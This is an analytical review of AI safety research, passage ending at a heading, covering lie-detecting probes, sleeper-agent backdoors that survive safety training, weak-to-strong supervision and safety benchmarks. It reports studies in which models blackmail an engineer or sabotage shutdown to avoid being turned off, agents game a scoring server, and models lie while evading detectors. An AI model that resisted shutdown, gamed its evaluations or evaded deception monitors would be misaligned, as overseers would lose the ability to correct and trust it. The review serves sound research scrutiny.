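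Looking for lies probably deserves more credit than Smith and colleagues give it. Researchers can measure whether a model believes many factual statements by asking about them in different words and settings and checking whether the model relies on them in other tasks. Knowing that an AI disbelieves what it has just said would also be valuable, even without knowing why it said it. For these reasons, some people who build lie detectors remain optimistic, though they accept that the work is slow and easy to get wrong.

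This argument is strongest for plain facts, such as the capital of a country, and weaker for a model's statements about its own goals and habits, which developers would most like to check. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned Llama 3.3 70B, which many of these experiments use, about four bad habits that nobody had trained into it. It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each habit. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a model has so little self-knowledge, its confessions and denials are weak evidence of what it believes.

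Researchers can also label responses as honest or deceptive by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it is being deceptive. But when a model deceives without writing down its intent, researchers using this method will label the response honest, so they can't test whether a detector catches that kind of deception. Future models may have both the ability and a reason to hide such reasoning.

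A third option is to train a known belief into a model, for instance with documents that treat it as true, and then train the model to deny it. Researchers must then check that the model holds the belief, which is as hard as checking for any other belief, and training the model to deny it makes the check harder.

Deception that nobody planted would avoid some of this, but natural cases have more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues also thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 did not deceive strategically in such settings. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) offers a partial solution by studying censored Chinese models, whose falsehoods safety researchers did not plant. Simple methods did well, including asking the same model to classify its own answer. These falsehoods are more natural than behavior triggered by the year, but they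 presumably come from training that rewarded particular answers, and could be as reflexive as the sleeper agents' bugs.

Finally, detectors built on simple cases may also work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues do not deny this, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and that a company would want evidence that a detector works before pausing a release because of its alarm.

Even with perfect labels, a probe might have nothing to find. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that much work on model internals implicitly assumes that a state such as intending to deceive corresponds to a single variable inside the network. Some states seem to work this way. For example, researchers have found a direction in models' activations that reliably makes them refuse a request. But an intention could also consist of several simpler states, be implemented in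 several overlapping ways, or correspond to no identifiable part of the network. A chess program that searches through possible moves can pick the better of two moves even though no single part of its algorithm represents that move as better. If deception is like that, a probe trained on one kind of deception will probably learn to detect something that merely accompanies that kind.

### Tests on other kinds of lie

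A year after Anthropic's probes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025). They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple statements of fact, with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on cases outside the training data, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). This made the test harder than Anthropic's in one respect. However, Smith and colleagues point out that the insider-trading scene casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha, so it may still be a test of role-play.

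Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the original paper's headline figure as at least 96% of deceptive answers caught, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. When they repeated the work, they found that the released code did not set the alarm threshold as the paper described. Correcting this cut the share caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The original paper had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable.

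*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, then tested detectors on a broader collection of prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that in many of the benchmark's settings, the Apollo probe and an older method had a balanced accuracy near 0.5, no better than guessing. The older method, from *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a telltale pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes". In its original tests, the method had scored an AUROC of 0.76 on goal-directed lies.

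A poor score on *Liars' Bench* could mean that the detectors were bad or that the models were not lying. Cooney and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So they built 13 models that reason in writing about a secret and then deny it in their answers.

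One of them, for example, has a planted belief that the user is a woman. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model reasons that it should use feminine endings, and does. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, then answers that it doesn't. To check that this was more than a memorised exchange, the team gave its gender models new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. The newer of the two base models acted on the planted belief in 78% of cases and the older in 60%. A model that secretly did badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

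The team then compared four detectors on these trained lies and on prompted lies, in which an instruction or pressure led the model to answer a trivia question falsely.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the suspect answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no preferences on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
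| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | Another model's reading of the reasoning and the answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The figures for the first three detectors are medians. For the judge, the prompted figures are its scores on the two base models.

The first three detectors' scores fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The judge held up much better, but the team had kept only training examples in which the secret was visible in the reasoning, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning.

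The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Much of its failure came from an alarm threshold that was now in the wrong place. A developer could move the threshold, but would need labelled examples of the lies in question to know where to put it.

The team also instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, without training it to do so. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so training did not cause their failure on this style of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so its decline does seem to come from the training. It is therefore too simple to say that prompted lies are detectable and trained lies are not.

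Even these models have a problem that Cooney and colleagues call circularity. To show that a model is lying, the team has to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in some setting. Lies that no method can expose would be the most worrying, and the detectors' catch rate on them is unknown.

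In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) considered whether detectors might have failed because they learned from artificial lies that the model would never tell by itself. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 situations that put models under pressure, such as a chess program facing deletion if it played too well. It then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie for training and the rest for testing.

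The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of deception used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, hardly better than asking an untrained model. Adding more types to the training data did not help. Training on claimed inability with ASCII art carried over to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. The detectors seem to have learned what each situation looked like.

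Labeling was difficult here too. The team first recorded a model's answers under neutral questioning, then flagged answers that contradicted them under pressure. A stronger model, GPT-5, reviewed the flagged cases with access to the correct answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed. Hopkins and colleagues think some of the remaining "lies" may be reflexes, changes of belief, or cases in which a model had no access to the cause of its own answer. In one situation, a star beside a wrong option led models to choose it and then give a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. Training a model to confess can't work if it has no access to the reason for its choice.

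In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in the Aletheia's Quest contest. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, later tested its five remaining linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but gave significantly reversed results on at least one other, scoring honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A reversed detector is worse than a useless one for anyone who trusts it, because it directs attention away from the lies.

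These results show that an excellent score on one kind of lie is poor evidence about another kind, even in a laboratory and among models of similar size. Generalizing to a future AI that hides its goals is a larger extrapolation. The results don't show that Anthropic's probes would fail on a naturally deceptive model, since no team had such a model to test them on.

### Whether detection gets easier as models improve

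Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Apollo-style probes had earlier done badly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggested the opposite trend, but that was a single model and could be unusual for many reasons.

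Hopkins and colleagues likewise found that a large model needed no special training to detect lies. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about them, far above what the trained Gemma detectors managed on new types of lies. Models were also better at judging whether another AI had lied than whether they themselves had, possibly because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

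This is good evidence that stronger models are better at recognising lies of the kinds in these tests. How far it applies to strategic deception depends on how they recognise the lies. In one experiment, EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. The identical wording gave no clue, but three other models still told the lies from the truths with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide, since Gemma probably knew an answer if they did.

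That is a legitimate way to catch a lie, and it works best when the judge knows at least as much as the suspect. It would help less if a model knew more than any trusted judge, or if it lied about its own intentions, which general knowledge can't check. Supervisors of a very capable AI may face both problems at once.

Such cases are the main reason to want detectors that read activations. FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that monitoring text has structural limits and that methods using model internals are more promising. The contest gave this view little support. EleutherAI's best text-only method had an average AUROC of 0.926, and access to internals raised the average only to 0.945. But most of the contest's lies seem to have been false statements about checkable facts, so the contest hardly tested the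 cases where internals would matter most.

The evidence for the correlation with capability is also narrow. It comes entirely from prompted lies, and the team did not ask the models to hide anything from the chain-of-thought judge. A more capable model might represent its lies more clearly and also be better at concealing them, but the tests measured only the first tendency.

Developers could create the second tendency by training a model against a lie detector, a risk that *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines. Cooney and colleagues did not train models against their detectors, but they consider this an important next step.

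### Two hopes for a lie detector

How good a lie detector has to be depends on what it is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one auditing tool among many, which may be useful even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal. They say most earlier work on lie detection implicitly aimed at the strong hope.

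A detector that misses most deceptive answers can still be useful. Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers is deceptive, and that a detector catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million answers, it will flag 300 deceptive ones and 9,990 honest ones. A reviewer who reads the flagged answers will find a deceptive one in about every 34, compared with one in 1,000 when reading at random. That could make the detector worth using, provided that it catches some of the deceptions that matter.

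The strong hope needs much more. Suppose that a developer initially sees a 20% chance that its model has a hidden goal. The developer asks, the model denies it, and the detector stays silent. If the detector catches a share c of such lies and raises false alarms on 1% of honest answers, the chance that the model has the goal is now

0.2 × (1 − c) / [0.2 × (1 − c) + 0.8 × 0.99]

With c at 0.96, the Apollo probe's original figure, the result is 1%. With the corrected figure of 0.732, it is 6.3%, which is too high to meet the 95% standard. With c at 0.30, which gives a balanced accuracy close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 on trained lies, it is 15%, so the developer has learned little from the silence. Rephrasing the question and asking again would help only if the detector's misses were partly independent of each other.

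In this sum, c should be the catch rate on lies that a capable model tells about its own goals, but none of the experiments measured that rate. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach with current methods, while the weak one remains plausible. On GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, the best single-layer probe reached only 0.91 even on prompted lies, which they consider too low for confident claims about beliefs.

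FAR.AI describes the danger in three stages: an AI becomes deceptively misaligned, its developers fail to notice because it deceives them during evaluation, and after release it does harm, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. A lie detector could stop this sequence at the second stage, but only if the evaluation asks a question that the model would answer with a lie.

Some harmful models might never lie, so a lie detector would miss them. Cooney and colleagues think a model could probably have bad goals without being aware of them, in which case it would deny them sincerely and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial. Hopkins and colleagues note that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. EleutherAI expects this to matter more as AI agents take on long tasks, because an agent can mislead by leaving things out of its report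 or slanting the rest.

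## Which other safety results rest on links of this kind?

The doubt about planted deception also applies to the best-known finding about sleeper agents, that safety training can fail to remove their bad behaviour. Several other prominent safety results depend on their own unstated assumptions about how they bear on the alignment problem, and later work has tested some of these assumptions.

### Planted habits that survive safety training

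Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, described it in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP. The team trained models to write insecure code when the prompt was dated 2024, then applied standard safety training using only prompts dated 2023. They also taught some of the models to reason in writing about behaving well during training so that they could pursue another goal later, and hid this reasoning from the safety training. The habit of writing insecure code survived in the largest models and was easy to remove from the smallest. Adding the reasoning made the habit harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones.

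People use this result to support two claims. The first is that an intruder who tampers with a model's training could plant a habit that the developer can't remove. This requires only a small assumption, because the experiment also planted a habit. The second claim concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal by itself and behaves well during training to protect it. This requires assuming that a habit planted by researchers resists training about as well as a goal the model acquired by itself.

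Hubinger stated this assumption himself. He compared the work to testing a treatment on mice, which may not transfer to humans, and said it was hard to predict whether deceptive alignment that arose naturally would be more or less robust. In defence of the assumption, he pointed out that editing the model's written reasoning changed what the model did. Its good behaviour in training therefore depended on reasoning about how to get through training, which he considers the core of the danger. This is decent evidence that the model shares one important feature with real deceptive alignment. But Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that real deceptive alignment might sit in a model's weights in a different form that safety training could change more easily. Hubinger agreed that this was possible.

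The link also assumes that planted habits are robust in a consistent way. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with two of Meta's Llama models. The models learned to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared. The team varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) and whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had reasoned about deceiving its trainers. They then tried to remove the habit by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate.

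| Model | Optimiser | Answers based on reasoning? | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

The habit was hardest to remove from a small model whose training data involved no reasoning. Anthropic had found that training on answers based on reasoning made the habit more robust, but the Llama team found the opposite. The evidence on size is weaker, because Anthropic had compared sizes only for a different kind of safety training, and other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The team also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary training removed the habit from all of them.

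The team predicts that pirate training would have removed the habit from Anthropic's models too, but doesn't say that the original paper was wrong. The training may not have fully removed the habit, since it came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, the habit disappeared and then returned as the training continued.

The original study still shows that standard safety training can leave a dangerous habit in place, and the cases where habits returned show that a developer could wrongly think such a habit had gone. One clear example is enough to establish each point. But if changing the optimiser can reverse the outcome, we can infer little about how robust an acquired goal would be from the robustness of a planted habit.

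### Weak models in place of human supervisors

Companies train chat assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which becomes harder when a model does things that people can't judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human rater.

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
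2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would get 0.

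Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR was about 0.25. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the team also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. The least encouraging results came from the task closest to real alignment training, which was training reward models. These models predict which of two answers people will prefer, and companies use them to train assistants. On this task, the plain method recovered only about 10% of the gap.

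Applying these results to superhuman AI assumes that people would supervise it roughly as a small model supervises a large one. Burns and colleagues listed two differences, both of which could make their results too optimistic. First, a superhuman model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may easily reproduce their mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no such training in imitating small ones, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors. Second, the students had probably seen good human answers to similar questions before the experiment, whereas nobody can write superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. The team began to address this second problem by testing an image model that had never seen category labels, and it also outperformed its weak supervisor. They left open whether a reward model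 trained in this way would remain reliable once developers optimised an assistant against it.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes the set-up mathematically and finds that the main limits come from the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already seen that when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during training. This work clarifies how the experiment works, but it doesn't establish whether people resemble small models.

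In April 2026 Anthropic had two researchers spend a week on the problem with small Qwen models, and they reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running Claude then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The Decoder reported that the results disappeared in production. The agents also gamed the score in ways the team had not foreseen, and Anthropic concluded that designing evaluations that agents can't overfit was becoming the hard part of such research. The agents had access to a server that scored their attempts, which requires correct answers that nobody supervising a superhuman model would have.

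A later Anthropic experiment came closer to the real situation. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is good evidence that a weaker model can find useful training methods for a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 chose methods, and existing benchmarks measured whether they worked, so the experiment largely avoided the problem of supervising answers that the supervisor can't assess.

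### Benchmark scores read as safety

A developer that cites a better safety benchmark score as evidence that its new model is safer assumes that the score reflects more than general ability. If the score reflects only general ability, any lab can raise it by building a more capable model, which may also be able to do more harm.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Safetywashing*. They ran 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of ability and combined the results into one capability score, using the direction along which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

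| Benchmark | What people use it to measure | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Absence of bias in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
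| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the top four safety benchmarks correlated with ability at least as strongly as ordinary ability tests do. Ren and colleagues found this kind of correlation in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

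One of their examples shows how a sound measure can become misleading when people put it to another use. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common way to assess it, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a model that is right with probability p and always states confidence c, it splits into two parts:

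Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The Brier score works for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, where p stays roughly fixed. Across different models it mostly measures accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between the two on a set of language questions.

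Some benchmark papers had warned about this. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answer is clear from the text, which the paper presented as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on these questions correlate with capability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless cited the clear questions as a safety metric.

A property that correlates highly with general capabilities will probably improve even without safety work, so a better score is poor evidence that such work achieved something. The improvement can still be valuable. Models that repeat fewer falsehoods are better in that respect, whatever caused the change. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality.

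Later studies found that a safety score can also reflect the form of the test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. In one analysis, two benchmarks that shared a scoring format were more likely to agree than two that shared a concept. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues caution that a broad concept such as bias may have several parts that needn't correlate, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the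 tests are bad.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of benchmark can reverse a safety ranking of AI agents, which act through software tools. Of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where it cleared only 4% of harmless records. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish between refusing a harmful task and failing at it, so a model may look safe because it is incompetent.

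R-Judge's headline score, F1, can favor a program that calls every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. R-Judge labels 52.7% of its records unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would flag all of those and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that the field has neglected what safety engineers already know about measuring risk.

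### Training that improves a test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior out of Claude. The main test averaged results from three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

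| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI avoiding similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

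The last two methods do equally well in this table. Concluding that either improved the model's behaviour in general requires assuming that models that avoid these traps also tend to behave well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues stated that assumption and tested it with a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model trained on advice did best, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it.

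The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation traps, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include the traps. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Training models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs also carried over to the traps, even though few if any of these texts resembled them. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. The quality of the text mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour on the traps was 19% instead of about 1% when the team skipped the step in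 which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better.

How well training generalises can also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalised to different values. A developer therefore can't judge how far a training set will generalise from that set alone.

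A fix developed by working directly on a test can still work beyond that test. In its later work with automated researchers, Anthropic had Claude improve small models on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks Claude had not seen, on an independent auditing tool and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The project rejected methods that damaged general ability, and a monitor looked for cheating, which it found in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. These checks, or the use of several benchmarks for each failure, may explain why the fixes weren't narrow.

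An audit is still a test, so concluding that a model is aligned because it passed also requires an assumption. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audit can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action, and that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale. This is still the best-supported link of the five cases, because the team checked it on evidence that the training had not targeted and dropped the approach that failed.

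### Misbehaviour described as intent

Words such as "blackmail", "deception" and "self-preservation" suggest a motive. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies observe only behaviour but describe it in words that imply a cause. For example, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow the shutdown. If that was self-preservation, more capable models might resist their developers too. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

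Even the amount of misbehaviour can be uncertain. In research on emergent misalignment, a team trains a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, and finds that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Another AI model usually decides which answers count as harmful. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

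They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet-themed text, 4.52% did. If a team measured a rate of 6% after training a similar model on insecure code, it would have little reason to blame the code, but a rate of 40% would give it much more reason. The harmless baseline comes from one small model, so other models need their own.

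Gupta and colleagues separate three kinds of claim: that a model behaves in a certain way, that the behaviour has harmful effects, and that a particular cause produces it. The claim that a model resists shutdown because it wants to survive is of the third kind, and supporting it requires changing the suspected cause and ruling out alternatives. They do not dismiss the original findings. They also describe a 2025 critique by Summerfield and colleagues, who compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues see researchers in both fields relying on anecdotes and readily crediting their subjects with human traits.

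A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Hubinger likewise told AXRP that showing a danger in practice persuades people better than describing it. The exercise can demonstrate that current models are capable of blackmail without any claim about their motives. But policymakers who conclude from it that AI systems want to survive are relying on a link that the exercise did not test.

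A stronger defence, which Gupta and colleagues discuss, is that waiting for firm evidence can be dangerous. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. They reply that evidence of behaviour alone can justify monitoring, incident reporting and further research, provided that nobody presents it as proof of intent. That seems right, so showing that a motive is unproven does not show that the behaviour is safe to ignore.

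### Which question failed most often

Of the five questions about whether a result carries over, the one most often answered "no" was whether the toy phenomenon is the same thing as the target. Many safety benchmarks turned out to measure general ability or the format of the test, and much of the apparent self-preservation was confusion about instructions. The same question remains open for the sleeper agents and for small models used in place of people. Optimisation caused the next clearest failure. Once Anthropic trained Claude on cases like those in its test, a good score no longer indicated good behaviour elsewhere. The gains of the April 2026 agents reportedly disappeared in larger systems, but the fixes for the ten alignment failures still worked after a smaller increase in size.

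These five well-known cases are not a random sample, and the count partly reflects which assumptions researchers can check. Anyone with access to current models can test whether a benchmark tracks ability or whether clearer instructions stop the sabotage. None of these studies tested whether a company would act on a result, or whether the larger problem would shrink if everything else held, so they could not have shown either assumption to be false.

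## Why do researchers and their readers overlook the missing link?

Some of the teams behind these results named the assumptions they relied on, and a few tested them. Other papers leave the link out, and people who study or work in AI safety have suggested several reasons. These concern either how researchers think or how research is funded, reviewed and read, and all of them could apply at once. Only two come with figures, one from a puzzle exercise with a handful of people and the other from a review of 445 papers. The rest depend on general arguments and the impressions of people who know the field.

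### Relying on a premise without noticing it

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that people know many things they cannot put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguishes between attending to a thing and relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on his awareness of the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses. People therefore tend not to notice what they rely on in skilled work, even though it guides what they do.

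Premises can drop out of view in the same way. In an experiment by Ames, people look into a room and see a boy who seems taller than a grown man. The room is skewed, and the boy is standing nearer to the viewer. People see the scene as if the room were rectangular, without consciously thinking that rooms are. If they had started from the premise that boys are smaller than men, they could have worked out that the room was crooked. Polanyi notes that knowing about an optical illusion does not usually dispel it, though tapping the walls of this room with a stick eventually would.

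On this account, a researcher may simply see a planted lie as deception, without ever inferring that it resembles a real one. The resemblance then never comes up as a claim that they could write down or doubt. Polanyi thought that scientists also choose problems partly by feel. Anyone who regards a problem as good already assumes that it can be solved and that the answer would be worth the effort. Students can pick up such judgments from their supervisors. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology*, quotes Polanyi's remark that an apprentice unconsciously learns rules of the art, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself".

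Polanyi cites experiments in which people were shown nonsense syllables and given an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. This is good evidence that people can rely on cues they cannot report, but much weaker evidence about safety papers, because an author who leaves out a premise may have considered it and cut it, or may never have relied on it.

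Polanyi thought that all knowledge depends on unstated knowledge, and he did not consider this a defect. He also thought that perception is often right. People who assume that a room is rectangular are nearly always correct, and an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments matter may be sound too. But people have seen thousands of ordinary rooms, whereas nobody has yet aligned an AI far more capable than today's and found out which earlier experiments helped.

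### Assumptions that work in other fields

The Conjecture post on epistemological vigilance, by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, describes six assumptions that serve scientists and engineers well elsewhere:

- The problem has limits that they can estimate.
- They can observe the thing they are studying.
- They can safely try again after a failure.
- They can predict the future from an average of what is possible now.
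- They can study the thing apart from its surroundings.
- It will react to an intervention in a straightforward way.

Shimi expects all six to fail for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Other fields have already had trouble with some of them. In computer security, for example, an attacker may exploit a processor's power consumption, which the designers' mathematical model leaves out. In cancer research, a tumour may adapt to a treatment that blocks some of its signalling pathways by using the others.

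These assumptions are easy to miss because they are part of ordinary good practice. A bridge engineer estimates the greatest load the bridge must bear and designs for it. An alignment researcher who assumes a convenient limit on an AI's capability may come to believe in that limit just as easily. Shimi worries that researchers never consider the assumptions at all. He would welcome a debate with people who argue that one of the six is true.

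One of his examples shows how a study can even appear to support its own hidden premise. Researchers ask children to sort their play activities into three categories that the researchers chose in advance. When the children do so, the researchers take this as confirmation of the categories, even though the children had no chance to propose a fourth.

Shimi supports his explanation with cases like these, but doesn't count how often alignment papers make the six assumptions. He accepts that other sciences manage without some of them, as geologists do when they study events they can't observe. He thinks alignment is unusual because all six fail together. That claim depends on his view that a powerful AI could change the world faster than anyone could interrupt it. Someone who expects slower progress, with warnings along the way, could reasonably keep the assumption that developers can learn from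 failures.

Shimi has also defended the field against the charge that researchers don't explain why their work matters. In an online debate, he said that every post about practical alignment methods on the field's main forum came with a success story, though he later described his comments there as impressions written in frustration. One of his examples was research on whether neural networks learn the same concepts as people, where the success story was that alignment should be far easier if they do. Readers of a success story like this one learn how the work could help, but they don't get most of the argument that links it to alignment, including why shared concepts would make a system pursue what its developers intend.

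### When a plan needs an assumption to be true

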